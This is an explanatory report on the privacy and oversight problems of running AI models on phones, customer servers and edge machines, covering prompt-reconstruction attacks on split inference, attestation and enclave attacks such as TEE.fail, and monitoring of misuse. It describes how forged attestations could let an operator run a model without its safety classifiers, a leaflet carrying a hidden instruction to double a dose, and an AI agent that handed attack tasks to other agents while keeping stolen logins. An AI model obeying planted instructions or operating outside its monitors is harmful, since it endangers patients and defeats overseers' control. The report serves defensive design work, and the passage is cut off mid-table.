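| Experiment | Model | Layers before the split | Attacker's knowledge | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Wang | Qwen3-8B | 5 | All weights | 99% of tokens in medical questions |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 16 of 32 | All weights | F1 of 87% for a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens |
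| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | About half of 80 | No weights, but access to the model's internal values | F1 of 91% for mental-health prompts, 60% for programming |
| Cunningham | Mistral 7B | 2 of 32 | Server's layers only | 59% of tokens |
| Cunningham | Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | Server's layers only | 35% of tokens |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | First and last layers on the customer's machine | Original weights, but not the customer's fine-tuned ones | BLEU of 0.88 for medical prompts and answers |

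The medicines assistant is closest to the case in the first row. Its developer trained the whole model, so if the developer also runs the server, the server's operator has the layers that run on the phone as well. If the model is open-weight, anyone can get those layers.

Cunningham's lower figures depend on the server's operator not having the local layers, and Cunningham suggests that customers fine-tune those layers to keep them private. Gu and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether fine-tuning is enough. Their customers fine-tuned the layers on their own machines, but ordinary fine-tuning changes weights so little that the original layers still worked well enough for the attacker. Cunningham's attacker was also weak, because it learned from only about 880 examples and treated each token separately. Cunningham calls the figures a lower bound, and they varied by about 10 points between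 runs.

An imperfect reconstruction can still reveal a secret. One attack by Dong and colleagues returned "boyfriend" where the patient had written "friend". In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), a sentence about a music video came back as "videos is filmed for supports of The song", which is ungrammatical but clear. Fan and Wang found medical text harder to protect than general questions, probably because rare medical terms are easy to tell apart from other words. These terms may well include the name of the drug a nurse is asking about.

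### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to run more layers on the phone before sending anything, but much of the text can still be recovered. With short prompts and Llama 2 7B, Dong and colleagues recovered text with an F1 of 88% after layer 2, 69% after layer 16, 75% after layer 24 and 56% after the last of the 32 layers. Huang and colleagues point out that with a split near the end, the device does over 90% of the computation, which leaves little reason to use a server.

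The phone can instead add random noise to the numbers. Fan and Wang compared this with their own defence, PriPert, which sets many of the numbers to zero and chooses which to keep so that a reconstruction has the largest errors. The next table shows their results for Qwen3-0.6B on general questions. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 4.

| Defence | Tokens recovered | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
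| Very weak noise | 98% | 3.16 |
| Moderate noise | 87% | 2.64 |
| Strong noise | 3% | 0.54 |
| PriPert, half the numbers removed | 31% | 2.92 |
| PriPert, 90% removed | 2% | 2.34 |

Noise strong enough to hide the question also ruined the answer. PriPert offers a much better compromise, but it took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful graphics card, compared with 1.0 for noise, and a phone would need longer. It also worked less well on medical questions with the larger Qwen3-30B. Removing half the numbers would be a poor trade-off for a question about a dose, because the attacker still recovered 44% of the tokens and quality was 2.58, down from 3.26 when PriPert removed a tenth.

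Gu and colleagues had more success by training the model for privacy. Their method reduces the information about the text that the customer's first layers pass on, and moves the last layers further from the original weights. For Llama 3 8B on medical questions, it cut the BLEU score of the reconstructions from 0.88 to 0.007 without lowering the model's task score. But on general instructions, the smallest model's task score fell from 0.22 to 0.155. The customer and the developer also have to train the model together, which few hospitals could do.

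Ordinary encryption protects the numbers from eavesdroppers on the network, but the server has to decrypt them to use them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the server calculate with encrypted numbers, but Cunningham cites slowdowns of 100 to 1,000 times from earlier work. With those slowdowns, the cloud GPU's 16 milliseconds per token would become 1.6 to 16 seconds, and its share of a 200-token answer would take 5 to 53 minutes.

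A server with a trusted execution environment slows the work far less, by a factor of two to three according to the figures Cunningham cites. But if the hardware does keep the server's operator out, the phone can encrypt the question itself for that server, and the model doesn't need to be split. Apple and Google have built their private clouds on this idea, so the important issue for them is when a request leaves the phone.

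### How Apple and Google decide what leaves the phone

Apple's private cloud is called Private Cloud Compute, and Google's is called Private AI Compute.

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Example of work on the device | Choosing which notifications have priority | Part of Magic Cue, which suggests useful information during chats and calls |
| Reason for using the cloud | The task needs more computing power than the device has | The task needs more reasoning or computing power than the device has |
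| Example of work in the cloud | Some image generation and proofreading | Some Magic Cue suggestions and summaries of recordings |
| Where the cloud models run | Apple's data centres and, for some newer work, Google Cloud | Google's cloud, on its own chips |
| Stated protection | Nobody but the user can access the data, including Apple | Data stays in a protected environment |

Apple says its software identifies the data a model needs for a task and may send the request to the cloud if the device is not powerful enough. The privacy promises in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* used to cover only Apple's own data centres, but *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extends them to another company's.

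Google gives a similar reason for using the cloud, according to 9to5Google, which reports that Magic Cue now uses Gemini models there alongside Gemini Nano on the phone. TechInformed adds that devices use attestation to check Google's servers before connecting, and that an outside auditor validated the initial design. (How much such checks can prove is a matter for the next section.)

In both descriptions, a request leaves the phone because it is difficult, regardless of how sensitive it is. Google's *Private AI Compute* recommends combining device and cloud models "for the most sensitive use cases". This is reasonable if the private cloud is as secure as the companies say, and it is better than sending the same text to an ordinary chatbot. But sending patient records to the cloud would still break a hospital's promise to its patients that the records will stay on the phone.

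### When a local assistant stops being local

Fallback can break such a promise without any attacker, because the nurse sees the same app and the same kind of answer wherever the model runs. There are three common ways this happens.

If a nurse's short questions about doses all stay on the phone, she may come to think of the assistant as local and then paste in a patient's full history. According to Wombatech's developer blog post *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's device model accepts about 4,000 tokens at a time, and the cloud model accepts 32,000. An app that receives a document too long for the device model has to shorten it, refuse it or send it out. The requests most likely to leave the phone are therefore often the ones that contain the most about a patient. Users may also be unable to guess which tasks are hard. Apple has given summarising an email as an example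 of work on the device, and proofreading one as a task that may go to the cloud.

If the phone's model is missing because an update failed or the storage is full, an app in Android's "prefer on device" mode sends the request to the cloud. The assistant still seems to be working normally, so the nurse has no reason to report a fault.

Google promoted on-device AI as a way to protect privacy when it launched the Pixel 10, then added Private AI Compute three months later, according to Gadget Hacks. Android Authority (2025) names Magic Cue and the Recorder app as the first features to use it. A company that had approved those features in the summer because they ran on the phone would have needed to review them again in November, even if it had changed nothing.

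The hospital can prevent all three by choosing a mode that returns an error when the phone's model cannot answer, and by blocking the app's access to outside model services on managed phones. It should also test these settings by leaving a phone online, filling its storage, pasting in a very long invented patient history, and recording where the phone sends data. A test in flight mode would show only that the assistant can work offline, and the same app may use the cloud as soon as it has a connection. The hospital should repeat the online test after every update to the app or the operating system.

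## Can hardware protect a model on a machine its developer does not control?

A nurse who sends a question to Apple's or Google's private cloud relies on hardware to keep the company from reading it. When the developer of the medicines assistant installs the model in the hospital's basement, it wants hardware to keep the hospital's administrators from accessing the weights. Chip makers sell much the same technology for both purposes, but a design that protects the nurse's question does not necessarily protect the weights.

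### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

The developer can encrypt the model's files on the server's disk (encryption *at rest*) and on their way there (encryption *in transit*), so that someone who steals the disk or taps the network cannot use them. But the server, like a phone app with an encrypted model, has to decrypt the weights to run them. On a busy server, the decrypted weights stay in memory all day, where an administrator with enough privileges can copy them.

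A *trusted execution environment* adds encryption *in use*. The processor encrypts whatever the protected program writes to main memory, using a key that stays inside the chip, and decrypts it only when needed for a calculation. The processor also stops other software, including the operating system, from reading the protected area, often called an *enclave*. On current servers the enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the hardware with others. Running programs this way is called *confidential computing*. It separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The developer therefore has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the hospital's administrators.

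### Releasing the key

An enclave is useful to the developer only if the weights never reach a machine without one. Suppose the developer keeps the decryption key on its own servers, where a program called a *verifier* decides who gets it. The release then has six steps:

1. *Encrypt.* The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the hospital, which can copy the file but cannot run it.
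2. *Measure.* As the enclave starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the result with the previous one: *M*ᵢ = hash(*M*ᵢ₋₁, componentᵢ). The last value is the *measurement*. Changing the firmware, the operating system or the inference program changes the measurement.
3. *Sign.* The verifier sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, that random number, and a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. This signed report is the attestation.
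4. *Check.* The verifier confirms that a genuine chip signed the report, that the random number matches, that the firmware has its security patches, and that the measurement is on the approved list. It also checks where the model and its other components came from.
5. *Release.* The verifier encrypts the key to the weights with the public key from the report, so that only this enclave can read it.
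6. *Renew.* The enclave decrypts the weights into protected memory. After a fixed time, say 24 hours, it deletes the key and the weights unless it passes the checks again.

Microsoft's September 2026 guidance, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, calls the last step a renewable lease, because a machine's state can change after it passes its check. The lease works much like the time-limited licence for the nurses' phones. Expiry doesn't protect weights that an attacker has already copied, though the machine may fail its next check and not receive the key to the next build.

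The hospital can use the same mechanism to protect its patients. Before sending a question, a nurse's phone can act as the verifier and confirm that the server runs a program that does not store questions. Both sides can rely on the same measurement, but each has to know what the measured program does. If the developer keeps its inference program secret, the hospital is approving the program's hash without being able to inspect the program.

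### Two checks, and what happens without them

Microsoft reduces step 4 to whether the verifier can trust the *runtime*, meaning the hardware and software that will run the model, and whether it can trust the *components*, such as the weights, tool descriptions, agent instructions and search indexes. Attestation provides evidence about the runtime. For the components, the verifier needs *provenance*, a record of where each one came from and how it was built.

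If the developer does not check the runtime, an administrator can add a few lines to the inference program that write the decrypted weights to disk. The weights themselves are unchanged, so their signature still verifies, the developer releases the key, and the hospital gets an unencrypted copy.

Skipping the check on components harms the nurses instead. If somebody replaces the assistant's drug reference with one that lists the wrong maximum dose, the attestation is still valid because the server's software is as approved. The enclave then protects the wrong reference from tampering.

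A signature on the components does not fully solve this, because an attacker who controls the build server can get malicious files signed. Microsoft therefore wants the build server to supply evidence about itself too, with a chain of such evidence leading back to hardware the verifier accepts. Few publishers are likely to manage that soon. None of the 198 GGUF collections that Liu and Tsai examined recorded everything needed just to repeat the quantization.

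### Four mistakes in WhatsApp's system

Meta uses AMD and NVIDIA enclaves to run AI features such as summaries of WhatsApp messages, which Meta itself is not supposed to be able to read. The security company that audited the system before launch found 28 issues, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four that correspond closely to the steps above:

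- *Settings outside the measurement.* The enclave loaded some settings after step 2. An insider at Meta could have used one of them to load extra code that recorded every message, and the attestation would still have been valid.
- *Hardware descriptions outside the measurement.* The host supplies tables that describe the machine's devices. A malicious host could have invented a device with permission to read the protected memory.
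- *A self-reported patch level.* The user's app believed the version number that the firmware gave. Old firmware under an attacker's control could simply have given a newer number.
- *No random number.* An attacker who broke into one enclave could have saved its report and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely.

Meta fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. It now takes the patch level from a certificate signed by AMD and ties each report to one connection. Trail of Bits concludes that enclaves can support private AI features and that the faults lay in how Meta had used them. It also expects other systems to repeat these mistakes, and a hospital is much less likely than Meta to pay for an audit that finds them.

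### Three designs and whom they protect

Google announced its *Android on-device AI seal* on 7 October 2026. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a protected virtual machine on the phone that holds personal data, such as an index of the user's emails and calendar. An assistant inside it could search the data and pass only a summary to Android. According to the Android Open Source Project, a *hypervisor*, a layer of software beneath the operating system, prevents Android from reading the protected machine's memory unless that machine shares it, and wipes the memory before returning it to Android.

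The design is meant to keep the data safe even if an attacker takes over Android completely. That threat is realistic. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) reports attacks that started from an ordinary app and gained full control of recent flagship phones from several makers.

For now, the seal protects the user's data and not the weights. Ang and Jiang describe running models inside the protected machine as a future integration. Once Google adds this, malware that controls Android will find it harder to copy a model from memory. The phone's owner is harder to stop, because on some phones the owner can unlock the startup software and then replace the hypervisor. Unlocking erases the user's data, which protects it from a thief. To protect the weights, a developer would also need to withhold the key from unlocked phones, which requires attestation and conditional release. Islet, a design for Android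 on Arm's confidential-computing hardware, includes both.

On servers, confidential computing has to cover the GPU as well as the main processor, since the GPU does most of the computation. Microsoft warns that otherwise a privileged user of the host may be able to read the decrypted weights on their way to the GPU. NVIDIA has built in support since its Hopper generation, and Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, dates the first such GPU to 2023. Confidential computing that covers both processors can hide the weights from the machine's operator if the developer controls the key, and the user's questions if the user's software checks the attestation.

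Operators can switch on NVIDIA's GPU protection without changing their programs, but outsiders have trouble checking how well it works. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University had to piece together much of the design themselves because NVIDIA keeps parts of it closed and undocumented. They note that data moves between processor and GPU along several paths, each with its own format, which gives attackers more places to look for mistakes.

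AWS's *Nitro* uses special cards and software to handle networking, storage and management in Amazon's servers. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that AWS launched the seventh generation on 1 December mainly as a faster card, with four times the bandwidth of the last one. AWS promises that even its own staff cannot reach customers' data, including on NVIDIA GPUs and Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. It also says that the companies whose models it hosts cannot see customers' content.

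AWS was already stating in 2024 that no Amazon employee had any mechanism for reading customers' data on Nitro machines, according to AWSInsider (2024). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written before version 7 by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Nitro was not a trusted execution environment in Intel's or AMD's sense, because it did not encrypt memory or protect against an AWS insider with physical access. Its attestation was easy to check, but AWS signed it, so a customer who doubts AWS gains little by checking it.

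| Design | User's data | Developer's weights | Who still needs to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android on-device AI seal | Protected from a compromised Android | Not yet protected | Google, the makers of the phone and its chip |
| Confidential computing on processors and GPUs | Protected from the operator, if the user's software checks the attestation | Protected from the operator, if the developer controls the key | Chip makers, anyone who can open the machine |
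| Nitro v7 in a customer's building | Protected from AWS staff and the model's developer, according to Amazon | Customer has no account on the machine | AWS, anyone who can open the machine |

In an AWS AI Factory, Anthropic's weights are safe from the customer largely because only AWS operates the machines. A promise that operators cannot read customers' data gives little assurance that the hardware would withstand physical tampering by a customer.

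### Attacks with the case open

Three attacks published in 2025 showed that opening the machine is cheaper than the industry had assumed. All three used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, so everything the processor stores in that module passes through it. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, puts the cost of two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. Both worked on servers with older DDR4 memory.

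Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on second-hand parts and assembled the interposer with tweezers and a soldering iron.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to the *deterministic* encryption that current server enclaves use for memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An attacker who can watch the memory can therefore recognise a repeated value without being able to read it.

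In TEE.fail, that was enough to steal the key that Intel processors use to authenticate their attestations. When a program signs something, it reads its secret key in small pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a table in memory. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry and watched which ones the program read. If the key has 256 bits and each piece has 4, the table has 16 entries, and 64 lookups reveal the whole key, whereas guessing it could take up to 2²⁵⁶ tries.

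With that key, an attacker can sign a report containing any measurement. In the hospital's case, the report would appear to come from a fully patched Intel enclave running the approved program, so the verifier would send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's GPU check by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer while their own workload ran unprotected.

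The next table adds a later attack that needs no interposer. The Ritual engineer supplies the times.

| Attack | Published | Hardware | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel servers with DDR4 | Under $1,000 and 45 minutes with the machine | Key for forging attestations |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Servers with DDR4 | An interposer in the machine | Secrets from protected memory |
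| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes with the machine, control of its operating system | Key for forging Intel attestations; signing keys from an AMD enclave |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | May 2026 | AMD's older EPYC Milan servers | Software only | Secret behind the chip's attestation key |

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's chips that requires no hardware. An attacker with the secret it exposes could probably sign as a fully patched machine, in which case checking AMD's certificate for the patch level, as Meta now does, would not help. The attack applies to one older generation of chips, which a verifier can refuse.

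The 2025 attacks targeted keys, but attackers can also take a model's weights from an enclave more directly. According to Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft did this by observing encrypted memory.

The manufacturers do not plan to protect existing chips against interposer attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD's technology is not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel takes the same position and told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption with an update. An older version of Intel's technology for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption on every write, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory, compared with up to 1 TB now. The 4-bit build of the largest Gemma 4 model would need about 34 times the older version's limit.

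### Who holds the machine

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a large cloud company, whose data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks. An attacker there would have to get an interposer past them or bribe an employee. In the hospital's basement, however, the people with physical access are the ones the developer wanted protection from, so confidential computing is weakest against the customer. The attack takes fifteen minutes and $1,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a strong model, even if an ordinary hospital may have no interest in trying it.

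Attestation doesn't show where a machine is. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it on suitable hardware in a basement and produce an Intel attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre.

Chuang and colleagues recommend that verifiers accept only machines in known secure locations, or even only individually listed chips. Intel has proposed a standard way for an operator to sign a statement that it possesses a particular machine. This helps a nurse's phone tell a real Google server from a fake one. It helps the developer much less, since an honest hospital would state that the machine is in its own basement. The developer would then have to rely on tamper-evident seals, inspections and a contract, or keep its strongest models out of such buildings.

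Running the model on a user's phone avoids having to trust a server enclave with private data. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether such enclaves resolve the conflict between AI features and private messaging. They find features that run entirely on the device less concerning. However, running the model on the device does not help the developer protect it, because every user then has a copy of the weights.

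### Speed, old hardware and lost connections

The slowdown from confidential computing depends mostly on how often data moves between main memory and the GPU, because the system has to encrypt it on the way. Suppose encryption cuts the transfer rate from 50 GB per second to 10 (invented figures). Loading a 62 GB model then takes 6.2 seconds instead of 1.2, but the server does this only once, and a nurse's question is only a few hundred bytes. If the GPU is too small to hold the model and has to fetch 20 GB of weights for every token, each token takes at least 2 seconds instead of 0.4. Cunningham cites a two- to threefold slowdown from earlier work, which could therefore be too high for one server and too low for another. Networking can also be a bottleneck. Ritual found that demanding workloads slowed severely in AWS's Nitro enclaves because all their traffic had to pass through the host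 machine.

Many machines lack the hardware. A hospital with NVIDIA GPUs older than Hopper cannot protect weights on them this way. Google introduces the AI seal with Android 17, but the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview* describes the underlying programming interface as optional and present only on supported devices. Most phones have a small secure area, but a language model does not fit in it. *AttestLLM* (2025) works around this by hiding a signature in each layer of an approved model. A protected part of the device checks the signatures while the model runs outside that part. This can show that a phone is running the right model, but it isn't designed to keep the weights secret.

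A verifier also needs fresh evidence, which a machine cannot send while it is offline. The developer faces the same trade-off as with licences on phones. A short lease stops the assistant during a long outage, while a long one delays withdrawal if somebody discovers a flaw in the server's firmware.

Microsoft advises disconnected sites to check and enforce the rules locally, and to postpone risky operations when the hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence. The hospital could run its own verifier on site. This would work well for protecting patients' data, since the hospital would be checking on its own behalf. But to protect the weights from the hospital, the verifier itself would have to run in an enclave, on hardware that the hospital's administrators can open.

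### A protected model can still do harm

An enclave prevents outsiders from reading or changing what is inside it, but it does not limit how the model uses its legitimate access. Suppose the assistant is allowed to update patients' drug charts, and a nurse pastes in a leaflet with a hidden instruction to double a dose. The model may follow the instruction and write the wrong dose to the chart, even though nobody has tampered with the weights and the attestation is still valid. Microsoft states this limit and recommends separate controls on the model's actions, outside the model.

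Attestation can at least help keep such controls in place. If the measurement covers the input and output classifiers as well as the inference program, the developer can refuse the key to any machine that tries to run the model without them. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes enclaves as a possible way to restrict and monitor AI systems without exposing users' data, but leaves open whether the security assumptions are acceptable. They may well be acceptable for a server in a guarded data centre. But an administrator with an interposer could forge the measurement, obtain the key and run the model without the classifiers.

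## What oversight is lost outside the developer's cloud, and what can replace it?

When the medicines assistant runs on the developer's own servers, every question passes through software the developer controls. Suppose somebody uses the website to plan a poisoning. The developer can respond in five ways:

- *Update the classifiers.* If the poisoner finds a wording that gets past the filters, the developer can block it for every user.
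- *Detect misuse across accounts.* Three accounts may each ask about one part of the plan, and only someone who sees all three can put the parts together.
- *Limit usage.* A cap on questions per hour slows down anyone trying thousands of jailbreaks.
- *Suspend users.* The developer can close the accounts.
- *Investigate incidents.* If a patient comes to harm, the developer can look up what the assistant answered and who else got the same answer.

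The table shows what remains of each power outside the developer's cloud. The third column assumes that the customer runs the machine, as the hospital does in its basement.

| Power | Another company's cloud | Customer's data centre | Offline edge machine | Open-weight download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update classifiers | Yes, through the cloud company | If the customer installs the update | At the next connection or visit | No |
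| Detect misuse across accounts | Among that cloud's customers | Among that customer's users | Only after the logs arrive | No |
| Limit usage | Cloud company can | Customer can | Only limits set in advance | No |
| Suspend users | Cloud company can | Customer can | Someone on site can | No |
| Investigate incidents | If the cloud company keeps logs | If the customer shares its logs | If the logs survive | Only from evidence that others publish |

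A customer can take over most of these jobs if it has the staff, but it can't detect misuse spread across many customers. Suppose the developer's system raises an alarm at ten suspicious questions in a week, and an attacker with stolen passwords for five hospitals asks four at each that week. The developer would see all 20 questions and raise the alarm, but a hospital using the same threshold would see only four and wouldn't respond. A hospital could lower its threshold to four, but it would then get many more false alarms.

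### Privacy against misuse detection

A person or program must read prompts to detect misuse, but many organisations will buy a model only if no outsider reads theirs. Anthropic already keeps what people type into its consumer apps, so this conflict mostly concerns business customers. The usual compromise was *zero data retention*, in which automatic classifiers check each request separately and the service then discards it.

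That compromise fails when an attacker spreads the work across agents and sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) acknowledges that many regulated customers struggled with the 30-day retention rule it had introduced to catch such attacks. In August, OpenAI said it could serve its most advanced models safely without retaining business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

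The two companies have since arrived at similar designs. Anthropic's, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, has been in public beta since November. OpenAI's is called Private Safety Processing. In both, the customer can keep its prompts and answers in storage it controls, and an automatic system scans them there for patterns across many requests, so nobody at the developer has to read the text.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems differ in who learns about a problem. Anthropic's system sends its alerts to the customer. Pogorelec notes that the alerts contain neither prompts nor answers, so the customer's security team has to look up the conversations in its own storage. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that gives the customer the full alert and OpenAI only the alert's category and severity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against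 the customer.

OpenAI's version is better when a customer's own managers are misusing the model, because an alert that goes only to the customer would warn them. Anthropic describes no equivalent signal to itself, although its contracts may provide for one. But OpenAI's signal is crude, because a toxicologist and a poisoner could produce the same category and severity. OpenAI would have to rely on the customer's explanation or suspend the account without knowing which of the two was using it.

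OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. OpenAI could not do this with a copy of the model on a disconnected machine, because the requests would not reach its service.

If no one at the developer or the cloud company is allowed to read prompts, software has to detect dangerous patterns, and someone at the customer usually has to act on them. Without such software, the patterns will probably go unnoticed.

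### What the companies have said about customers' buildings

It is much less clear who looks for misuse when the model runs in an AWS AI Factory on a customer's premises. As of early December 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI or AWS appears to have said.

Amazon promises that neither its staff nor the models' developers can read the prompts, but that doesn't settle whether software checks them for misuse. Anthropic says its new safeguards will support Bedrock, the service that provides Claude in an AI Factory. But Anthropic's list of supported services dates from September, three months before Claude was available on customers' premises, and does not mention AI Factories. OpenAI discusses storage that customers control, which is different from running a model on their premises.

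Bedrock's ordinary rules may apply inside an AI Factory, Amazon's on-premises hardware. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for Anthropic's programme get zero retention until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Those checks could run inside an AI Factory without anyone reading the text. Review by AWS staff, which some developers require as a condition of access to their models, would be harder to arrange. Cornelißen cites The Register's view that a pledge not to store data is "a promise rather than a technical barrier", and that Amazon's on-premises hardware is more attractive for that reason. But a technical barrier would also keep out employees with a legitimate reason to review the data.

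A hospital group considering an AI Factory should ask whether automated checks run in the building and who receives the alerts. The contracts may settle both points.

### Watching without sending the text out

Three main methods allow some monitoring of a model on machines that neither the developer nor a cloud company operates, while keeping the text on those machines.

A *local classifier* runs beside the model and checks each question and answer. It works without a connection and reveals nothing to outsiders. On a phone, however, it uses scarce memory that the model also needs, and anyone who holds the phone can switch it off or practise getting past it.

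The developer can instead make the customer responsible for monitoring. OpenAI already does this in part, since customers with zero retention are responsible for making sure that their users follow its policies. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*, describes a tool for this that lets a customer's security team inspect every prompt and tool call before Claude processes it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers must now staff the alert queue themselves.

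That queue can be long. Suppose the 10,000 nurses' phones handle 200,000 questions a day, and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless question in 1,000. That makes 200 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, they take nearly 17 hours to check, which is full-time work for two people. With one real case of misuse a day, 200 of every 201 alerts are false, and the two people will soon be skimming them. A large bank can afford a team for this, but a small hospital probably can't.

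With *aggregate reporting*, devices send numbers instead of text. Each phone might report once a week how many questions it answered and how many the local classifier flagged in each category. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends collecting similar figures from edge machines, such as the number of inferences and the model's confidence, and watching for sudden changes in the rate. This would expose a stolen phone that answers 5,000 questions a day instead of 20, but it would miss a single question about an untraceable poison, because one flagged question looks like any other in a weekly total. Someone who alters the app can also make it report false numbers.

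Combining the three helps somewhat, because a security team could use the totals to decide which phones to check first. But none of them restores the view across customers that would have let the developer catch the attacker with five stolen passwords.

### A fixed component that approves actions

Most of the harm an assistant can do by itself comes from its access to other systems, and limiting that access does not require reading its conversations. Microsoft recommends placing a *mediator*, which is ordinary code with fixed rules, between the model and everything the model can change. The mediator treats the model's output as a recommendation.

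Suppose the assistant proposes a new dose for a patient's drug chart. The mediator checks that changing a dose is on its list of allowed actions, that the patient is on this nurse's ward, that the dose is below the drug's maximum, and that the assistant hasn't already changed this chart in the past hour. If all four checks pass, the mediator releases a credential for that one change. The model never holds a general password to the chart system, so a hidden instruction in a leaflet can't make it use one.

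The rules do not depend on the developer, a connection or the model's good behaviour, so they work just as well with an open-weight model if the operator wants them. They do not protect against an operator who intends harm and leaves the mediator out.

A permitted action can still be wrong. If a drug's maximum is 40 mg a day and a frail patient should get 15 mg, an instruction to double the dose to 30 mg is wrong but still allowed. Microsoft acknowledges this problem and calls for independent approval, an interlock or a fail-safe for actions that are dangerous or irreversible. Here, a pharmacist could approve every increase. The mediator also has no effect on advice. If the assistant shows the wrong dose on the screen and the nurse gives it, the mediator has no software action to block.

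The rules also need protection from tampering. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of an attacker who changes a safety alarm's trigger from 150 pounds per square inch to 500. The alarm still works, but the pipe bursts before it sounds. The operator should therefore sign the rules, and the mediator should check the signature before loading them, as a phone does with a model.

### Logs that wait for a connection

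An edge machine without a connection can still record what it does. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends *store-and-forward*, in which the machine signs its log entries, keeps them, and sends them when the connection returns. It suggests recording the AI's actions, any human intervention, hashes of the model and firmware, sensor state, attestation results and inference statistics.

Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one so that deletions can be detected. If somebody removes entry 50, the hash in entry 51 no longer matches. This method can't detect entries cut from the end of the log, because no later entry remains to show a mismatch. The machine can reduce that risk by numbering its entries and sending the latest number and hash whenever it connects, even briefly. If an attacker destroys the machine, any log data it hasn't yet sent is still lost.

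A delayed log can help people investigate an incident and sometimes prevent the next one, but it arrives too late to stop the action it records. It also creates a new store of sensitive data. On a nurse's phone, the log should be encrypted and record only what an investigator would need.

### Fail-safes that ignore the model

When an AI model controls physical equipment, software checks are not enough, because the same fault or intruder may disable both the model and the checks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to find every point where AI interacts with such equipment, identify the worst possible outcome at each, and confirm that there is a safe fallback that does not rely on the AI. If there is none, they should add one, such as an emergency stop or a spring-return valve.

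In a spring-return valve, a motor holds the valve open against a spring. When the power fails or somebody presses the emergency stop, the motor releases it and the spring closes the valve. No computer has to detect the danger or carry out a stop command. The designer must still choose the right resting position. A fuel valve should usually close when the power fails, but closing a valve that supplies cooling water could cause an accident.

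The guidance also recommends kill switches that work whatever the AI does, regular tests of them, and training so that operators can take over by hand. The training is easy to neglect, and if a model has run a plant well for three years, the people on site may have forgotten how to run it themselves.

### A valve that loses its connection for two days

In an invented example, a factory runs a model on an edge machine to control how much gas reaches a boiler. More gas raises the steam pressure, which should stay between 6 and 8 bar. A digger cuts the site's only network cable at 6 pm on Friday, and the connection returns at 6 pm on Sunday.

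The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests choosing one real device and answering four questions about it, which the factory should have done long before Friday.

| Question | Answer for the boiler |
|---|---|
| What does the device decide autonomously? | How far to open the gas valve, once a minute |
| What inputs influence those decisions? | A pressure sensor, and a forecast of steam demand from the cloud |
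| What happens if it fails or an attacker controls it? | Too little gas stops production; too much could burst the boiler |
| What fallback exists? | A simple controller without AI, a pressure switch, a spring-return valve and an emergency stop |

The third answer is severe, so the fallback has to be strong. The guidance says the operator should prioritize safety mechanisms, network separation and human override where the fallback is weak.

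The cable carried more than the forecast. Without it, as Microsoft points out, a site can't rely on live detection, new rules or revocation. A mediator in the boiler house therefore applies stricter rules when the connection fails:

| Action the model proposes | Connected | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|
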